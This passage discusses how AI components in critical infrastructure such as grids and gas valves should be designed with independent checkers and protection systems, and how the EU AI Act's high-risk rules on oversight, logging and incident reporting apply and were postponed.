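Advice about design should last longer than advice about what AI can do. Giving the protection system separate sensors was a good idea in 2010 and will remain one as AI improves. A claim that language models are too unreliable for a task may be out of date within a year, whereas IEC 61508 will have gone more than 15 years between editions. Regulators could deal with this by setting the failure rate that a safety function must achieve and updating the evidence they require for each type of AI.

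### The legal position

CISA's guidance is voluntary. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. High-risk systems include those intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A neural network that decides when to shut a gas valve clearly fits. An AI component that schedules pumps to save money is a harder case, because it has no safety function but its failure might still cause a flood. The definition doesn't settle whether an operator may cite the checker and the protection system as proof that such a failure would be harmless. A checker that only applies fixed rules written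 by people probably doesn't count as an AI system.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and robustness. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness. The people who oversee the system must be able to interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state. On a grid, this means another controller must be ready to take over.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the critical-infrastructure category, and from 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as lifts.

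Once the rules apply, companies will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Regulators should then learn about some failures that operators now don't disclose. But an unsafe action that a checker blocks would not normally count as a serious incident, so the reports alone won't show how often checkers prevent accidents.
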